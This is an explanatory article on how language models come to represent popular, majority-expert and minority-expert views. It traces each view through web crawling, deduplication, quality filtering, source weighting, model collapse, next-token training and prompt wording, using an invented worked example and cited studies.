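# How language models represent conflicting and minority expert views

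## What it means for a model to represent a disagreement among experts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on trillions of words, most of them from the web, and people now ask them questions they once took to a library or a professional. Experts disagree on many of those questions, such as the effects of the minimum wage, the interpretation of quantum mechanics and the existence of free will. Coverage of these disputes on the web is very uneven, and a popular claim may appear many thousands of times while a careful dissenting argument appears once. Studying how a model represents conflicting expert views means tracing what happens to each position between the training text and the answer a user reads.

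### From text to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers first collect and clean a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model learns. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in these documents, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formal statement that training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the text. The model thereby comes to approximate the conditional probabilities in the data, which are how often each token follows a given stretch of text.

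Pretraining produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models as extremely good predictors of their corpus, able to continue a novel, a forum argument or a politician's speech as its supposed author would. A base model is not yet an assistant, and when given only a question, it may continue with another question because some documents are lists of questions.

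Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. The main techniques, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), are further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and code, outputs that are verifiably correct. This stage is much shorter than pretraining. For the larger version of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 of post-training. The difference in duration is weak evidence of which stage matters more for the wording of an answer.

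In the last step, called sampling, the software draws the next token according to the probabilities the model gives to every possible token, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts the draw by replacing each probability $p(x)$ with one proportional to $p(x)^{1/T}$. A value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, but the order of the tokens never changes. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature can therefore only flatten or sharpen the model's existing distribution.

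### A minority of experts and a minority of documents

For the later arithmetic, suppose that 1,000 distinct documents take a side on some question. Of these, 600 state A, a popular view that no expert in the field holds. Another 300 state B, the view of most experts, and the remaining 100 state C, a minority expert view. These are the counts before copying and filtering change the weight of each position. If each B or C document represents a different expert, 300 experts hold B and 100 hold C.

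| Position | Documents | Document share | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, popular view | 600 | 60% | 0% |
| B, majority expert view | 300 | 30% | 75% |
| C, minority expert view | 100 | 10% | 25% |

B is the settled opinion of three quarters of the field but accounts for less than a third of the text. Such a mismatch is not unusual. In the training mix that *Olmo 3* describes, academic documents make up 13.6% of the tokens but only about 2% of the documents (83.8 million of 3.87 billion). These figures show how small a part of a corpus scholarly writing can be, and how much its share depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. They don't measure expert opinion on any particular question, since experts also write web pages and many academic documents will be irrelevant to it.

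A model that reproduced the proportions in the text exactly would favour A in 60 answers out of 100, B in 30 and C in 10. The ratio of B to C is still three to one, as it is among the experts, because the popular documents only add support for A. If a prompt could get the model to set aside those 600 documents, for instance by asking what researchers in the field think, its answers would split 75/25 between B and C. Whether real models can do this is a nontrivial empirical question.

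Counting each document as one expert is crude and can be badly wrong. Suppose ten authors write all 100 documents for C, while 300 different people write the 300 for B. C's share of documents stays at 10%, but its share of experts drops from 25% to about 3%. A minority expert position is one that a minority of qualified people hold, however much they publish, and a prolific school may well write most of the papers on its favourite topic.

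### Three senses of "represent"

Asking whether a model represents view C can mean asking whether it can produce C at all. One can test this by naming the view, or a person who holds it, and checking whether the model gives a recognisable account. It can also mean asking whether C appears in the default answer, the reply to a plain question that names no school, author or point of view. Or it can mean asking how many people out of a thousand would see C if each put that plain question to the model.

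*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) draws a closely related distinction for values and perspectives. A steerably pluralistic model, when given a perspective, answers in a way that faithfully reflects it. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set of replies or within a single reply (the name comes from the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinion). A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

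Applying these definitions to expert disputes rather than values can create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. In the invented case, C qualifies because of its evidence and A because of its popularity. A reply that gave A, B and C a paragraph each would satisfy the definition, but it would give a view that no expert holds the same standing as the views that experts do hold. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the reply could state how much support each answer has. Ordinary assistants may already present a range of views reasonably well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the suggestion that current training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long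 conversational answers typically include a few different perspectives.

Representing views in proportion requires choosing which distribution to match. Matching the documents exactly gives a 60/30/10 split, and matching the experts exactly gives 0/75/25, so no model can do both with the same default answer. Sorensen and colleagues concede that it is unclear whose distribution a general-purpose system should match.

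A model can describe a spread of opinion fairly well without reproducing it in its own answer probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well models could reproduce the way groups of people had answered survey questions. The methods included having a model write out the percentages and measuring the probabilities it placed on each answer option. Each attempt's score was its distance from the real survey result, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete miss. GPT-4's written percentages scored 0.229. Its answer probabilities scored 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 for treating every option as equally likely.

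The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small post-trained model to flip a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, and the model put probability 0.678 on heads. In a wider test, the model named the requested distribution correctly for at least 90% of targets in five of six families, but its draws were still far off. Larger models without special training did no better. Both experiments concern surveys or toy random draws, so neither shows how models treat expert disputes. But they do show that we can't assume a model will give B in three quarters of its answers just because it correctly reports that three quarters of a field hold B.

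### The claim that models average their sources

A common account is that a language model averages the internet. Dewey Labs, a company that sells question-answering tools built on the material of individual experts, makes this argument in its newsletter. It compares training to a blender, calls the output "the internet average", and says that "a thousand casual mentions of a claim outweigh one rigorous analysis". The company has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but many people without one would say much the same.

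*GPTs and Hallucination*, a 2024 article in *ACM Queue* by Waldo and Boussard of Harvard, is an early scholarly account of how language models handle consensus and controversy. They argue that for a few centuries people have trusted claims because experts tested and reviewed them. The web added crowdsourcing, in which a large group argues its way to an answer, as on Wikipedia or Reddit. They see language models as the next step, since a model generates "the most common response" given everything that people have asked and answered online. Because most people mostly try to describe the world accurately, they argue, the common answer is often right. They therefore hypothesize that models will reflect the consensus where there is a lot of text and general agreement, but will give questionable results where text is scarce or the subject is controversial.

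The test ran weekly from late March to late April 2024, using five prompts on four systems: Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The prompts included a request for two papers on ferroelectric polarisation, an obscure topic, and a request to describe climate change, a controversial one, in three words. All four systems produced well-formed citations, but the details were rarely right. ChatGPT-4 sometimes named a group of scientists who had published together but credited them with a paper they had not written. In one week, its words for climate change included "solvable". According to the paper, some scientists could dispute that description, but it reflects the wider discussion online.

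Waldo and Boussard take these results to support their hypothesis, but the support is thin and mostly concerns the part about obscurity. Invented citations show what happens when the relevant text is scarce, not when it conflicts, and the climate prompt has no set of correct answers to score against. Waldo and Boussard did not measure how much training text covered each subject, and they acknowledge that the companies were altering every system except Llama while the test ran. One later figure fits the part about consensus. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a finding by Volk and colleagues that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were fabricated when the questions concerned topics with broad, established agreement. None of this shows what a model does with B and C.

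The label "consensus machines" comes from a headline in The Decoder, *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*. It doesn't specify whose consensus is meant, and that matters a good deal. "Solvable", if the authors are right about it, is a small case of A crowding out B. Dewey Labs describes a case in which the expert majority (B) crowds out a dissenter (C). It complains that a model asked about wine in pregnancy repeats the health agencies' advice that no amount is known to be safe, and leaves out the economist Emily Oster, who reads the same studies differently. One can regret the loss of C and still think B is the right default answer, but A is much harder to defend.

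"Averaging" also runs together at least three claims about mechanism, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Taken literally, the word means that training blends the positions into a mean. Suppose A, B and C estimate some quantity at 0, 10 and 40. The blended answer is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7, a figure that none of the thousand documents contains. A mixture would instead keep the positions separate and weight each one, so that repeated questions would produce 0 most often, 10 less often and 40 occasionally, but never 7. Researchers can test for blending by looking for in-between answers and then asking the model for C directly. If training had blended C into the mean, no prompt should be able to recover it, so a model's ability to give a clear account of C on request is strong evidence against this reading.

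A looser reading is that frequent text outweighs rigorous text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, states the general principle that patterns overrepresented in the training data become overrepresented in the outputs. This is compatible with a mixture. A test would vary the number of documents while holding their quality fixed, then vary their quality while holding the number fixed. If only frequency counts, B stays at 30% however good its 300 documents are. But frequency alone gives A 60 answers in 100, and the popular claim is usually stronger. Dewey Labs, for example, writes that the most frequent position "wins". For A to get close to 100 answers, a further step, such as sampling at a low temperature, has to favour the position that is already ahead.

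The third thing people mean is that post-training might teach the assistant to give one safe reply. That reply need not be A. It could be a remark that opinions differ, or it could be B if the people who rate answers prefer the official position. Post-training does involve some averaging, but across raters rather than documents. Sorensen and colleagues point out that methods that learn from human preferences implicitly fit the model to an average preference and treat disagreement among people as noise. Marks and colleagues suggest how this narrowing could work. In their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which then produces nearly all the replies. They say they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

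A natural way to test the selection claim is to compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same questions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) did this for human behaviour in general and found that post-trained models matched people less well than their base models did. The average standardised differences were small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. The study did not cover expert positions. If post-training affects them in the same way, C is more likely to be recoverable than the blender image implies, because a view that post-training has only pushed out of the default answer may still come back when a user asks for it by name.

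## How collecting, copying and filtering text sets the weight of each position

The 60/30/10 split in the invented case counts each distinct document once, but distinct documents seldom count equally in a real corpus. Before training a model, developers choose which pages to fetch, which copies to delete, which documents to discard as poor, which sources to count extra, and how many times to train on what remains. They rarely make these choices with a particular question in mind, but each choice can change a position's document share, which is the fraction of the training text on a question that states that position.

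Suppose the web holds 10 copies of each A document, 2 of each B document and 1 of each C document, and a quality filter later keeps 20% of the A documents, 80% of the B and 50% of the C.

| Stage | A, popular view | B, majority expert view | C, minority expert view | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As crawled, with copies | 6,000 | 600 | 100 | 89.6%, 9.0%, 1.5% |
| After removing every duplicate | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
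| After the quality filter | 120 | 240 | 50 | 29.3%, 58.5%, 12.2% |

A's share of the text falls from nine tenths to less than a third. These rates are invented, and real pipelines are messier at every step.

### What the crawler reaches

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A claim repeated on thousands of sites will enter the archive even if most of those sites block the crawler, but a position that appears on only a few pages enters only if the crawler can access at least one of them. If the publishers of half the B documents and half the C documents block the crawler, and no publisher of A does, the counts of distinct documents for A, B and C go from 600, 300 and 100 to 600, 150 and 50. A's share rises from 60% to 75%, even though nobody has published or retracted anything.

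In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open collection built from Common Crawl, for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These include editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC and controlled ones such as Russia's RT. In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their page count more than doubled around 2016. In 2024 the independent outlets' page count fell several-fold while the controlled outlets' changed much less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawlers.

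The exact percentages depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had just moved the US government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the shift will hardly affect answers to most English questions. It matters more on subjects that state outlets cover heavily and in languages with little other text, such as Uyghur, where 17.8% of all pages came from state media. The study describes the data, and its one test of model answers supplied the articles along with the question, so it can't show how training on them affects a model.

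### Copies, and the rewrites that escape removal

To find exact duplicates, software reduces each document to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and deletes any document whose fingerprint it has already stored. One changed character gives a different fingerprint. Near-duplicate removal is more tolerant. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs, $X$ and $Y$, usually by their Jaccard similarity:

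$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

The software divides the number of runs that both documents contain by the number that at least one of them contains. If the result is above a chosen cut-off, it treats the two as copies and keeps one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* places this step between language identification and quality filtering, and cites Lee and colleagues (2022) for it. In the invented case, this step raises C's share more than any other, from 1.5% to 10%, because C had no duplicates to remove.

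But light rewriting is enough for a copy to avoid removal. Replacing every tenth word of a 500-word article with a synonym breaks the five runs that include each replaced word, so about half the runs survive and $J$ is about 1/3. Replacing every fifth word leaves no run intact, so $J$ is 0, although the article still makes the same claim. With a cut-off of 0.75, the software keeps both the original and the rewrite in either case. Newspapers make similar changes to agency stories. One drops the second half, another adds local quotations, and a third rewrites the story in its house style.

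If the software removes all of B's spare copies but keeps 4 of every 10 A copies because they differ enough, the counts become 2,400 for A, 300 for B and 100 for C. A then has 85.7% of the text and C has 3.6%. These shares are much closer to the raw crawl than to the clean 60/30/10 split. Comparing meanings instead of words would identify A's rewrites, but it would also merge the 300 B documents, even though 300 people may have reached the same conclusion separately.

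In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched C4, a widely used web corpus, for hip hop lyrics and found altered copies. Some were embedded in other text, and some had censored words or spellings such as "goin" for "going". Exact matching would have missed these, so Deas and colleagues looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 tokens.

Copies also survive when developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, as FineWeb's developers did. An article that stays online can then enter the corpus repeatedly over the years. Li and colleagues count 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. A model trained on all of FineWeb would therefore process each of these articles about twice on average. A careful minority text could benefit in the same way if its page stays up and the crawler keeps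 returning to it.

### What quality filters select for

The simplest filters remove documents because of their form, regardless of what they claim. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb excluded a document if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. Such rules remove menus and keyword lists, but they will also remove some casually typed forum posts.

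Many developers then add a classifier. They collect a small reference set of documents they consider good, train the classifier to tell these apart from ordinary web text, and keep the web documents with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)+p_{\text{LQ}}(x)}$$

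where $p_{\text{HQ}}$ is the document's probability under the high-quality reference set and $p_{\text{LQ}}$ its probability under the ordinary web. Suppose one document has the values 0.02 and 0.01, and another has 0.04 and 0.08. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.33, even though the second is twice as typical of the reference set. A document scores well only if it is also unlike the bulk of the web.

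Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on data filtered in this way. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on a science test but often made them worse at predicting the reference documents. The researchers conclude that the "quality" in these scores is close to similarity of style or subject. The formula does not include truth or strength of evidence. B and C can still gain from such a filter because of their style, if careful writing looks different from the rest of the web. The researchers did not study viewpoints.

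Developers often filter text by how suitable it is for teaching in schools. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb rated as educational by a classifier trained on another language model's ratings. *GneissWeb* reports that the stricter cut-off leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a looser one leaves 5.4 trillion. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar score, from 0 to 5, for how well a document suits primary and grade school teaching. Its developers kept the top 50% of documents in one late phase of training and the top 35% in the next. A textbook summary of B should score well on that scale, while a technical paper that defends C against B would probably score lower, however good its argument.

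That is why the invented filter keeps 80% of B but only 50% of C. C's share of the text still rises, from 10% to 12.2%, because the filter removes so much of A. But C's share of the expert documents falls from 25% to about 17%, because the number of B documents for every C document rises from three to 4.8.

The audits discussed here measure whose language and whose names filters remove. None measures how filters treat minority expert positions, which is a related but separate question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites Lucy and colleagues (2024) as finding that quality filters often systematically exclude communities and topics. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. This result is less reliable because an automatic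 classifier selected the texts. When native speakers checked the classifier's selections in C4, they found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts it rated 80 to 90% likely to contain the dialect, and in 23% of those it rated higher. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a filter arguably should remove.

Toxicity filters can also discard informative text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This figure is not an error rate for a whole corpus, because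 the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The audit also gives little evidence about expert text. Its closest example is probably a flagged sentence explaining how people scrape a wart to examine it.

Neither audit measures how the removals affect a model's answers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critique of a widely used toxicity-scoring service, points out that filtering happens before a model is trained, so the model cannot learn from text that a classifier wrongly removes. Wrongly removing 50 documents from each position would eliminate half of C's documents but only a twelfth of A's.

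Some developers do consider viewpoints when they filter text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian-language web text on these subjects disproportionately reflects one state-endorsed view. The developers therefore filter that text by topic. Correcting document shares by hand is reasonable here because censorship has produced part of the apparent agreement. But filtering by topic can also remove the few Russian-language documents that dissent.

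### Counting some sources more than once

After filtering the text, developers decide how much of each source to use. SmolLM2's developers, who were building a small open model, compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web corpus with more varied and conversational text. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. After trying several ratios, the developers settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which nearly matched the better of the two corpora on most of the tests. They chose the ratio for its test scores, so any effect on the balance of opinion was incidental.

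Giving some sources extra weight can raise or lower C's share, depending on where its supporters publish. Suppose the developer of the invented corpus counts academic journals twice. If all the surviving B and C documents are in journals, the counts go from 120, 240 and 50 to 120, 480 and 100, and C's share rises from 12.2% to 14.3%. If B is in journals but C's supporters write on their own websites, the counts are 120, 480 and 50, and C's share drops to 7.7%. The majority can therefore gain first from the filter and then from the extra weight given to sources considered good.

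Repeating the whole dataset doesn't change each position's share of it. Four full passes through the data, or epochs, would turn 120, 240 and 50 documents into 480, 960 and 200 readings. But developers often repeat data after filtering it, because a strict filter may leave too little text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes test runs that used either the best-scoring 10% of the Arabic data repeated 10 times or the best-scoring 20% repeated 5 times. With the 10% cut-off, a small difference in style score can decide whether a document counts ten times or not at all.

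### Whether the weights reach the answer

A lopsided corpus need not produce a lopsided model, but most of the work described so far examines only the data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined both the data and the models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from corpora used to train three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining corpora, about 5% of documents were political, with 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3 had a smaller share of political documents, about 2.5%, but were more lopsided, with left-to-right ratios of about 4.5 and 6.3.

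The researchers then scored the documents and the models' own answers for support or opposition on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. But each correlation was calculated from only eight points, and the one for Pythia was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say this association doesn't establish that changing the data would change the answers.

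Their figures also give some reason to doubt that a real filter would have as large an effect as the invented one, which cuts the ratio of A to B from 2 to 0.5. Olmo 3 trained first on a broad corpus and then on a smaller, more strictly filtered one. The left-to-right ratio was 1.77 in the broad corpus and 1.66 in the filtered one, so filtering barely changed the ratio, although the least curated corpora did differ in how strongly they leaned on a few issues. The comparison isn't quite fair, because left and right both have their newspapers, professors and forums, so a filter for style has little to separate them by. A popular misconception and a technical consensus probably differ more in style, but that is a guess. An audit that labelled documents by expert position could test it.

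Stronger evidence of an effect comes from changing the text and comparing the answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for Chinese state media in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They first looked for state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus. According to their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they compared runs of five words and counted a match at a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more. Two documents of equal length with no repeated runs would match if they shared a fifth of their runs. This test is loose enough to catch partial rewrites that duplicate removal would leave in the corpus. The results show that a source with a small share of the corpus can have a large share of the text on a particular question. Some 3.1 million Chinese-language documents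 matched, or 1.64%, but the rate was 24% among documents that mentioned plenary meetings of the Communist Party.

The researchers then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model, on such articles. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. Among the corpus studies in this section, only this one traces a change in answers to a change in training text. It shows that a modest number of documents can change a model's answers when they are grouped together at the end of training. The same 6,400 documents scattered through trillions of words might have much less effect.

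The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Human raters judged answers in Chinese more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than answers in English in 75.3% of comparisons. State media may well be part of the reason, but so may other differences between Chinese and English text. Co-author Brandon Stewart says in an account by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that states' efforts to control the media can influence language models unintentionally.

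### Shared corpora and machine-written text

Developers share much of their data, so a document that one pipeline loses is less likely to survive in another. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and two large ones with Apertus-8B. Even the pretraining corpora of the three models they studied, chosen for their lack of overlap, had an average correlation of 0.96 in their stances on the eight issues, so separate collections from the same web can evidently be very similar.

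*Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) reports that research from Emily Wenger's laboratory at Duke University found that models' outputs became more similar as their training data overlapped more. Kayser-Bril also ran a small test, asking models from OpenAI, xAI and Google for lists of 200 dates in world history. Two ChatGPT lists had on average 18 events in common out of 100, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. Switching developers therefore added little variety, though the test can't show whether shared training data was the cause.

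Models also write text that later crawlers collect. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites an estimate by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that 74.2% of new web pages contain AI-generated text, and another estimate that 30 to 40% of active web text is synthetic. A page with some AI-generated text may still be mostly human work, so the first figure gives little indication of how many new pages are mostly machine-written.

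Training models on the output of earlier models may cause model collapse, a decline in quality and variety. Rare positions are the most likely to disappear, even if each model learns the shares in its data perfectly. Suppose a model writes only 20 documents on the question and the next model trains on nothing else. If C has a 12.2% chance of appearing in each document, the probability that it is missing from all 20 is $0.878^{20}$, or about 7%. If the chance is 1.5%, C's share of the raw crawl, that probability is about 74%. Once C is gone, no later model in the chain can learn it from the chain's output.

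Peterson's 2025 model of knowledge collapse concerns people as well as language models. In it, people choose between cheap information from AI, which covers mainly the centre of the range of views, and more expensive sources that cover the whole range. If the AI is cheap enough, too few people pay for the rare material and public knowledge narrows. C could then be forgotten even if libraries still held every paper defending it. This outcome depends on people undervaluing the sources they miss, since anyone who expects a rare source to be useful has a reason to look for it.

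In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (December 2025) tested whether using several different models slows the decline. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, the copies generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round. They repeated this ten times and measured how well the models still predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model trained on all the data did best for the first two or three rounds, depending on the model family, but then got rapidly worse. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. When the researchers used a larger model, sixteen did best.

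This supports the idea that models with different training data can correct one another's errors. It is less informative about C, because the researchers assigned text at random, so no model specialised in a school of thought. They also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, which can improve or worsen without any position appearing or disappearing. The models were also very small by current standards, with 125 to 350 million parameters.

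The main objection to forecasts of collapse is that new text adds to human writing rather than replacing it. Hodel and West acknowledge this. When they replaced 10% of the machine-written text with original text in each round, the single model declined less, though several models kept their advantage over it. In the invented case, accumulation keeps C in the corpus, but its share still shrinks. If the 410 filtered documents stay and models add another 410 that never mention C, its share falls from 12.2% to 6.1%. After nine such additions it is 1.2%. Developers can counter this by filtering out machine-written text or giving known human sources more weight, so the outcome depends on curation as well as on the amount of machine-written text.

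Forecasts of when collapse will happen are weaker still. Satharasi and Iyengar base theirs on the similarity between English Wikipedia articles in each year from 2013 to 2025. That similarity was already rising before the public had access to large language models. They suggest that earlier neural networks for translation and text clean-up caused the rise, but stricter house style or more standard templates could have had the same effect. A trend that began before its supposed cause is a poor basis for predicting when that cause will do serious damage. By one later measure, the range of claims in model answers has also grown since 2022.

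## What next-token training learns from documents that contradict each other

After copying and filtering, the invented corpus holds 120 documents that state A (the popular view), 240 that state B (the majority expert view), and 50 that state C (the minority expert view). The text doesn't mark which view is right. In pretraining, a model only has to predict the next token, so what it should learn from these 410 documents depends on how training scores its predictions.

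### Why the best prediction is a mixture

Suppose every document contains the words "the best estimate of the effect is" and then a figure. As in the earlier example, A documents continue with 0, B documents with 10 and C documents with 40. For simplicity, treat each figure as one token. The model gives the three continuations probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$, and for each document training charges it the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the figure that actually followed. The average charge is called the cross-entropy:

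$$L(q)=-\left(f_A\ln q_A+f_B\ln q_B+f_C\ln q_C\right)$$

Here $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$ are the document shares, 0.293, 0.585 and 0.122. The charge is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these shares. To see why, take any other set of probabilities and subtract the charge for matching the shares exactly:

$$L(q)-L(f)=\sum_i f_i\ln\frac{f_i}{q_i}\;\geq\;\sum_i (f_i-q_i)=0$$

The inequality holds because $\ln z$ is never greater than $z-1$, and the two sides are equal only if every $q_i$ equals $f_i$. In the invented case, matching the shares gives an average loss of 0.93 per document. Giving each figure a third raises the loss to 1.10, and putting 98% on B and 1% on each of the others raises it to 1.92. A model that puts almost all its probability on the majority figure does badly because its loss is large on every document that disagrees.

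Training approaches this balance through many small adjustments. Each C document raises the model's score for C in proportion to $1-q_C$, and each A or B document lowers it in proportion to $q_C$. When $q_C$ is 12.2%, 50 increases of 0.878 cancel 360 decreases of 0.122. If $q_C$ were any lower, the increases would outweigh the decreases.

The mean of the 410 figures is 10.7. A model that always wrote 10.7 would give zero probability to every figure in the corpus, so its loss would be infinite. The mean would be the best answer if the model had to output one number and were scored by its squared distance from the true one. Cross-entropy ignores numerical distance, so a wrong token is penalized equally whether it is close or far off. The "blended mean" reading of averaging is therefore wrong for an ideal learner. It would produce a compromise figure only if some documents contained it, for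 instance because a review article had calculated one, and only as often as they did.

The derivation does not involve truth or evidence. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining raises the probability of the sentences in the corpus, usually without information about their source or date. Its example is the UK prime minister, who is Boris Johnson in text from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from 2022. A model trained on both might settle on the more frequent answer or vary randomly between the two, as the mixture alone predicts.

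### How the prompt changes the weights

The shares in the derivation are shares among documents that fit the context. If the prompt mentions 2020, most of the matching text will name Johnson. A prompt that suggests a particular school of thought shifts the shares in the same way, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the shift.

Suppose the prompt includes a technical phrase that is 20 times more likely to appear in C's literature than in documents for A or B. The odds on C were 50 to 360. Multiplying by 20 makes them 1,000 to 360, so C's probability rises from 12.2% to 73.5%. The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of wording.

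| Wording of the prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29.3% | 58.5% | 12.2% |
| Casual, 3 times likelier in A documents | 55.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% |
| Academic, 10 times likelier in B and C documents | 4.0% | 79.5% | 16.6% |
| A phrase 20 times likelier in C documents | 8.8% | 17.6% | 73.5% |

Academic wording makes the model much less likely to give A but only slightly more likely to give C. Even if a prompt ruled out A completely, the model would give C only 17% of the time, matching C's share of the expert documents. To get C most of the time, a user has to write something that distinguishes C's literature from B's, which someone who has never heard of C is unlikely to do. No real prompt is perfectly neutral. A casually phrased question resembles the pages where people ask such questions, and the answers on those pages may favour A.

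### Viewpoints as directions inside the model

A model whose answers shift in this way must have information about what kind of text it is continuing. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict a label. If the probe also predicts the label for examples outside its training set, the label corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

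Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters to write statements in the name of each of 552 US politicians, nearly all members of one Congress. For each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, they fitted a linear probe to predict the politicians' scores on a standard liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. The best heads gave rank correlations of about 0.85 for politicians left out of the fitting, and non-linear probes did no better.

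That correlation doesn't by itself show that the models place moderates between the extremes, because a probe that detects only party membership can reach about 0.87 if two parties of equal size don't overlap on the scale. Better evidence is that the same probes, with no further fitting, also predicted the slant of news outlets. For one of the models this correlation was 0.80, using the 32 best heads together. Kim and colleagues could also shift a model's essays towards either side by altering the activations of these heads. The model kept the two sides distinct within a single unaltered essay on immigration, where the probe's reading changed as the text moved from supporters' arguments to opponents' arguments.

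*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate direction for each of several political dimensions, on the view that their representations do not overlap. But a viewpoint is probably more than a fixed direction that a model applies more or less strongly. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and compared how they represented more than 9,000 common words. In their main test model with no assigned role, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). In the liberal role, words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while in the conservative role, words nearer "conservative" did (0.79).

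Across eight models, the differences between the two roles also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative text. This suggests that the models can recover much of how each side connects ideas, even though they learned from both sides' text together. It also complicates the use of probes, because a model's role can affect the results. When Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth on uncontroversial statements and applied them to models in a political role, the ratings of controversial statements slanted towards that role.

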